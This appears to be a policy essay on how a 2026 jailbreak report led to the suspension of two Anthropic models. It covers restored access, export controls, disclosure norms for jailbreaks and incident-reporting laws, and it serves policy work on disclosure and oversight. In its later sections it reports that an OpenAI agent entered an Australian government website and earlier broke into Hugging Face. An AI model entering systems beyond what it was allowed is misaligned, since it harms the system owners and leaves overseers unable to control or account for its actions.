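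The Copilot date comes from a GitHub message that TraeAI (2026) reposted. The evidence for Google's and Microsoft's clouds is weaker. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* said access was still being restored on all three big clouds. Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, reported that Anthropic had announced the return on Wednesday 1 July across its own platforms and cloud services. If so, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were at most about a day behind.

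The return on Bedrock was also uneven. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, got an answer through a route that uses American data centres. Its attempts through a worldwide route failed, and a newer interface couldn't find the model in any of five regions. Classmethod hadn't tested that interface before the suspension, so that fault may have been older. The model was now listed in five regions, up from two, but no longer in Stockholm. Customers whose software used Stockholm would presumably have had to change it.

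Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to models from many developers, gave the most useful notice. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told customers that the model was the same but the classifiers had changed, warned that routine coding might trigger the classifiers, and recommended setting up a fallback model. A platform can write such a notice only if the developer tells it what has changed.

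Platforms also have to pass on the developer's safety rules. GitHub normally arranged for Anthropic to keep no Copilot data from Claude models, but Fable 5 required storage for up to 30 days. GitHub therefore left the model off by default for businesses, and their administrators had to accept the storage rule before anyone could use the model. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 in a category called Covered Models, whose rules on data storage, safety reviews and access apply wherever customers buy the model. AWS (2026) announced that it and Anthropic had built a system that lets eligible customers keep the stored data in a cloud environment they control. This should help a hospital or law firm that needs the model but can't let data leave its control.

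Better records of who is using a model can also make a suspension narrower. A company that resells a model may send thousands of people's requests through one account, so blocking the account cuts them all off. Since November, Google has let resellers attach an anonymous label for each user to their Gemini requests. Google can then trace misuse to one user and is less likely to cut off the rest.

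### Security partners

The members of Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 three days after they got it, but many could presumably go back to the earlier Mythos Preview. At launch, AWS (2026) offered Mythos 5 to a small group of customers who already had Preview. Axios's claim that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities seems too strong for anyone who still had Preview.

Some American defenders lost access for a different reason. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5 amid the supply-chain dispute (article linked from Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Defenders' access can therefore depend on a dispute unrelated to a jailbreak.

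American organisations regained access first, on 26 June. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, said they operate or defend critical infrastructure and include many Fortune 500 companies. The administration had not explained publicly how it chose them, so a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software would not have known how to be included.

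Domestic organisations were the easiest to readmit because the order was an export control, and because US officials can check an American electricity company more easily than a foreign one. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's permission also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a British one.

That is a reasonable way to control access, but it excludes people whose work protects Americans. Companies everywhere use much of the same software, so a flaw that a German team finds and reports may get fixed in American hospitals too. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times, in the report carried by The Irish Times, that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. She argued that allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence at that time.

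Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. But the order, as written, required a licence before Anthropic could give the institute's British staff access to the model.

Allied governments seem to have received little explanation. The European Commission, which had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said after the order that it was assessing the implications for its citizens. That sounds as if it had just heard the news, though it may have known more than it could discuss. In Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Cynthia Lee of the security firm Delinea said the American actions could influence how Asia-Pacific policymakers think about regulation. Governments could also rely on open models they can run themselves, as Constellation Research suggested companies might do.

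When the export controls ended, foreign Glasswing members still had no date for getting Mythos 5 back. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced since then whether or when they regained access.

A developer can't give a partner access that the government has forbidden, but it can prepare for the partner losing access. If a partner has used Mythos 5 to find 40 flaws and has reported only 10 to the companies that must fix them, it needs its records of the other 30 and someone at Anthropic who can answer questions about them. The developer could save those records outside the model's service and agree in advance on an older model the partner may use. The government could name an office where allied cyber agencies can apply for an exemption, and it could promise a decision within days.

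### Amazon's report

Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass it had found, which got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to US officials. Some accounts say he spoke with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, while the Financial Times reported that he discussed the issue with officials on Friday, so he may have had conversations on both days.

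Jassy may not have wanted the government to act against Anthropic. According to the Financial Times, he raised broader concerns about what frontier models can do. Amazon said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't disclose such discussions. That could mean officials approached Amazon first, though the company didn't say so explicitly.

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and it both sold access to Claude through its cloud and developed its own AI models. As an investor and seller, it stood to lose money if the government withdrew Fable 5, which makes its warning more credible. But as a rival developer, it could benefit from Anthropic's trouble, and as a cloud host, it had its own security and reputation to protect. These interests don't show that Amazon acted in bad faith, but they are a good reason to publish who reported what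 and when, which Amazon has declined to do.

Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting the scale for grading jailbreaks. Its experience finding jailbreaks should help with that work, but Amazon shouldn't be the only outside judge of its own report.

### When should a finder go to the government?

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and makers work together, allows 45 days.

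These periods are longer than a hosted model should need. A software maker has to write a fix and then wait for millions of people to install it, while a model developer can change the safeguards on its own servers for everyone at once. But the developer may never be able to rule out that a reworded version of the same jailbreak will work, so a deadline of a week or two would make more sense for a first fix than for a complete one.

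Anthropic had much less time than that. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, and Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June. Unless Amazon had tested the model before its launch, Anthropic had the report for about two days before a cabinet member knew about it. According to Axios, the administration's complaint was that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. If Anthropic refused to look into the report, Amazon had a reason to take it further. But failing to fix a problem within two days doesn't show that a company is ignoring it.

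The usual rules of disclosure allow telling the government early, provided the details stay confidential. Early notice is right when attackers are already using the jailbreak, or when officials can protect likely victims, for instance by warning power companies. It is also right if the developer won't answer, or if the same method works on several companies' models and someone has to alert them all.

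The last reason may fit Amazon's finding best, if other models could do the same thing. In that case, the government should have warned the other developers too. There was no known attack to justify the hurry.

It also matters which official a finder tells. Staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, can run a jailbreak on several models and compare the results. A Treasury Secretary has to rely on other people's judgement and may hear about a technical finding without the comparison needed to interpret it. A finder who goes to the government should send the same written report to the developer and to a technical body, and record when each received it. Senior officials would then get advice from people who had tried the jailbreak themselves.

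### A place to send jailbreaks

Outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the HackerOne programme that Anthropic announced on 30 June. The announcement covered only cyber jailbreaks, so someone who got the model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus would need another channel.

Anthropic promised a round-the-clock team to monitor jailbreak reports, which is useful because a report left unread from Friday evening until Monday gives attackers a whole weekend to exploit the jailbreak. The June order itself arrived on a Friday evening. But Anthropic set no deadline for confirming how severe a jailbreak is, or for repairing any but the most severe.

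The announcement also didn't mention payment, a deadline for answering researchers, or when researchers may publish their findings. Those terms affect whether they use the programme or go elsewhere. Anthropic might reasonably promise to acknowledge a report within a day and grade it within three days, and name an outside body to settle disagreements about the grade. Anthropic would have an incentive to underrate a jailbreak of its own product, and a researcher hoping for a reward or publicity would have an incentive to overrate it.

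Anthropic has separately committed to telling the government about significant jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a researcher reports through HackerOne may therefore reach officials, but only if Anthropic agrees that it is significant.

### Duties to report serious incidents

California and the EU already require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 2027. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

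| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or stealing weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour warning goes to a body such as the police |
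| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

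California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The European list is broader, since one death or one serious cyberattack can qualify. The code also calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

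### The Australian website

On 18 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website. The government was told on 10 September, 84 days later.

The reporting deadlines run from the day the developer learns of an incident, so the dates 18 June and 10 September alone don't show whether OpenAI was late. If OpenAI had learned of the incident on 18 June, a five-day deadline would have ended on 23 June and a 15-day deadline on 3 July. A report on 10 September would have met a five-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 5 September, and a 15-day deadline only if it had discovered it on or after 26 August.

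The rules probably didn't require OpenAI to report to Australia. Under California's law, entering a website is reportable only if it leads to injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer in the way the law describes. New York's law wasn't in force. The EU rule might have applied if the entry was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI sold the model in Europe, but it doesn't clearly cover a purely internal research model. Even if it did apply, OpenAI would have had to inform officials in Brussels, not the owner of the website.

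Ordinary data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that was broken into. Australia's scheme, for example, requires an organisation that holds personal data to tell the people affected when a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. The organisation can't do that if it doesn't know an AI agent got in.

Starting the clock at discovery also gives companies more time to report incidents if they are slow to search their logs. OpenAI was still finding new incidents in September, months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A better rule would require a developer that finds one intrusion to search for similar ones by a fixed date.

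The developer should tell the victim before the regulator, or at least at the same time. Within about three days of identifying whose system its agent entered, the developer could tell the owner when the agent got in, what it did, which internet addresses it used and whether it copied anything, and correct any errors later. Speed matters because many organisations delete their access logs after a few weeks or months. After 84 days, an agency may have to rely on an account of what happened from the company whose agent caused the problem.

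### Must a developer report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody?

California's and New York's laws generally don't treat a jailbreak as reportable merely because it could cause harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer to doing so, because it covered a critical failure of safeguards that gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law into line with California's.

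In the EU, a jailbreak that causes no harm isn't a serious incident. If it is severe enough, it could still undermine the developer's argument that its model's risks are acceptable, and the developer would then have to update the report it gives the AI Office. The bypass Amazon found in Fable 5 would hardly have been that severe if Anthropic's description is right.

Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks even when nobody has misused them, which is more than these laws require of developers.

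A duty to report every jailbreak would send officials too many trivial findings. A narrower duty could cover jailbreaks that give attackers abilities they can't get from other tools, with a confidential report to CAISI within a few days. But the developer would decide which jailbreaks met that standard. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding added nothing to what attackers could already do, so it wouldn't have had to report it. Whoever finds a jailbreak would therefore need the right to send the evidence to CAISI directly.
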